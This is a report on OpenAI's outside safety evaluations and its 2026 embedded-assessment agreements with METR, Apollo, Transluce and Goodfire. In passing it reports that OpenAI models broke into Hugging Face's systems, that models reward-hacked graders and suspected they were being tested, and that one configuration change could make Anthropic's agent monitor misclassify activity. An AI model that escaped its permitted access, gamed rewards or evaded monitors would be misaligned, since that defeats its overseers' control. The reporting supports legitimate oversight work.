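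Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and any work an evaluator produces with them. Results may stay confidential even after a model is released, because the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" that the public never received. Evaluators often test these early versions. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

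OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators can publish without approval if they independently test a model after its release. OpenAI makes the final decision on what to include from an evaluator's report in its own system cards.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator who wants access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and usage credits, which it also uses for research and engineering. OpenAI counts the credits as compensation.

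METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material and would not judge its conclusions. METR changed no conclusions in response to the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it also called it an excellent step forward.

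In its gpt-oss review, METR originally compared a draft of OpenAI's research paper with the published version when discussing the company's unclear criteria for High capability. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considered the draft confidential. METR complied and said its conclusions had not changed, but the cut removed evidence on the point where METR was most dissatisfied.

METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI has not suppressed METR's conclusions. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI has blocked another evaluator's conclusions, because the terms of the agreements are confidential and a blocked evaluator might be unable to say so.

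### Legal rules and an outside rating

OpenAI now also discusses outside testing in documents it writes to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a one-paragraph section on outside experts, OpenAI wrote that it "may" seek their input, including from independent evaluators, to assess risks or judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises evaluators nothing specific there, although its wording cannot weaken whatever the laws require. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists third-party evaluations among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

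OpenAI's practice compares well with that of its competitors. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine AI companies from a panel of seven experts, who graded against absolute standards using evidence collected up to 3 June. OpenAI received a C overall and a C+ for risk assessment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+ in that category, but the institute placed OpenAI first, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing".

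The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safety test results. Under the governance framework, outside experts may advise that group on whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's leaders could therefore override the group even when it agreed with an outside evaluator's objection.

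## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These embedded assessments give the evaluators access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, documents and employees. Before that, third-party evaluators had mostly tested nearly finished models over the internet.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, long before anyone outside OpenAI would normally have examined the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this. Apollo believes some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses its own unreleased models. A misaligned model might start running somewhere without the company's permission, or tamper with the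 training of its successor.

Apollo also pointed out that safety depends on how a company runs its models, including whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do when they see something worrying. An outsider with access only to the model cannot check either. Testers also cannot fully trust a model's good behaviour if the model suspects it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in many of Apollo's samples.

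*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for remote testers, but they would have struggled to confirm that it matched the real one, which changes constantly.

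Companies have reasons to hesitate over on-site assessments. Charnock and colleagues accepted that evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover things that damage a company's reputation or create legal trouble. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that agree to them run these risks. Charnock and colleagues still thought the benefits were substantially greater, and noted that banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors. They suggested borrowing protections from those industries, such as a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

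OpenAI's first embedded assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at the company examining what its agents had done. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

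Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that, in a separate pilot, METR had deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's principles

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz described Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

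Altman's promise was much easier to check than the 2024 pledge to "explore more opportunities" for testing. Charnock and colleagues take employee-like access to mean roughly the access a company gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They recommend that the company give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should tell them the reason.

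OpenAI followed on 22 September with a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. It named four areas to assess and seven principles for conducting the assessments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Much of it relies on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case combines specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and must also state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

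One of the four areas is independent assessment of the safety cases, from training to release. OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence holds up, whether its teams kept to the conditions they had set, and whether its training methods reward deception or cheating. Another area is testing safeguards. Assessors with partial access to the systems' inner workings would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in cyberattacks and biology. They would also study how AI agents interact with access controls and other barriers under realistic conditions.

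OpenAI wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and developers may request redactions. Allowing time for repairs is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but harder to justify when a finding is merely embarrassing.

### The four agreements

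On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These resources can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

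Apollo's assessment covers the widest subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

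For the first stage, OpenAI promised to provide Apollo with selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records from its monitoring systems. It also promised computing power and access to researchers who could explain the material. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on the remaining claims.

The emphasis on training follows from earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour whatever their grader seemed to reward over the instructions of users or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Testing the final model might detect this behaviour, but testing checkpoints can also show when it appeared.

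METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the model at different points in the run and read records of monitoring and of what the model did in training and tests. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed limits on access and resources. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another assessment of its monitoring. METR's usual rule is to take no payment.

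Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether its models are aligned, and good results on weak tests would be little evidence that they are.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also run some of their own tests and review selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

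Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and temporary workspace. Both organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an outside check. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said the findings were mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to trust OpenAI's claims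 than a report written for outsiders would.

### What assessors can publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The earlier contract excerpts contained no such limit on OpenAI's power to withhold approval. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

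Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. That category is broad because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers would then know that something important was missing but could not judge it for themselves.

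Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But Charnock and colleagues noted that staff may disclose more in informal conversations than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not taken to management. A company may be least willing to confirm such statements, and assessors may find them hard to establish by other means.

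Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A main argument for working inside the company was that such models can be dangerous before release, so this restriction keeps some of the most relevant evidence unpublished. It may matter less for Transluce's main question, because a poorly designed test could show the same fault when Transluce runs it on a released model.

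Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, including what the public cannot see. Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to company executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can also go to the committee directly.

In 2024, OpenAI had not described any way for outside evaluators to bring concerns to the committee. Transluce can now do so, and the committee can halt a release. The value of this access depends on how much time the committee's part-time members can give to technical disputes and whether they will overrule the company's managers.

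### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several outside researchers thought the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk meaningfully to employees.

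Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx argued that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work.

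OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

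Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, and he considered all four assessors good choices. But he argued that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

A dispute the month before had increased suspicion of the limits on conversations with staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner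 of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The accounts may overlap, because an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still share something the company's rules forbid. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the dangers of letting AI companies regulate themselves. The remaining staff have reason to be careful with outside assessors. An approved list might reassure the people on it that they are allowed to talk, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a problem without managers knowing.

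Anthropic had already offered outside evaluators more generous terms when OpenAI announced its agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI, by contrast, covers a single training run. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

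Even under those terms, the company keeps considerable control over evidence. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

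Apollo had already said that its terms with OpenAI fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. By early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, Apollo was publicly objecting to the access OpenAI gave it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training".

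If that remained the scope, Apollo could test little of what OpenAI had announced. Three of OpenAI's four claims concern evaluations, internal use and the detection of a model's reasoning. Apollo could check the fourth, about training, against only a fragment of the evidence. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer was "insufficient to assess the claims", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

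Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to widen the access later, and its announcement did divide Apollo's work into stages. But for the first stage alone, the announcement listed access to several kinds of record and more than one model.

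Apollo could make the complaint because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under a stricter confidentiality agreement, outsiders might have learned of the problem only from Apollo's final report, or not at all. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.
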